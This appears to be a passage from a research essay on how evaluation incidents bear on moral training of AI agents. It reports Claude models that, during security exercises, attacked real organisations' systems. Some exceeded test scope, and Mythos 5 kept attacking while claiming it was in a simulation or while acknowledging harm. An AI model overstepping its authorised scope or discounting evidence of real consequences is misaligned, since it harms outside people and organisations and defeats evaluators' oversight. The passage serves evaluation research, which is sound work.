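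Models can also make the opposite mistake. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' computer systems during security exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. They also ran without the security safeguards in Anthropic's released products.

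Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Researchers restarted the model at different points in the exercise and gave it clearer evidence that it was not. It became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but its actions changed little until the evidence was unambiguous, and then it stopped. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier events were much more likely to recognise it as real. This suggests that the model's pursuit of the task had biased its judgement.

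Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. Opus lacked information about whether the attack was permitted, which a payoff table would normally specify in advance.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate case in which AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. As in the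 collective-risk game, answering correctly did not reliably lead to acting on the answer.

Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a problem, even if the model says it is in a simulation. The incidents support this advice, because models that described their surroundings as simulated did real damage. However, the incidents do not show that models behave badly as often in simulations as outside them. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, and Anthropic is cautious about how far those results apply to the real world.

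These findings are also weak evidence about agents trained to cooperate in games. The incidents involved general-purpose models that had been asked to break into computer systems, and neither Anthropic nor AISI tested whether moral rewards would have changed what the models did. One of the four incidents involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and a later version had the highest cooperation rate in the 25-model comparison. A single case involving a different version cannot establish how cooperation in games relates to behaviour in security exercises, but it is a reason not to treat a high cooperation rate as proof of good behaviour in general.

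A fine-tuned language model could suspect that it is being tested, whereas a small network trained in a grid world could not, because it has no information about anything outside the game. Researchers could give moral training to one of two copies of a language model, then give both a task that could affect outsiders and vary how clearly the prompt indicates that the consequences are real. Singh's experiments compared models with and without moral training, but only on written stories and questions.
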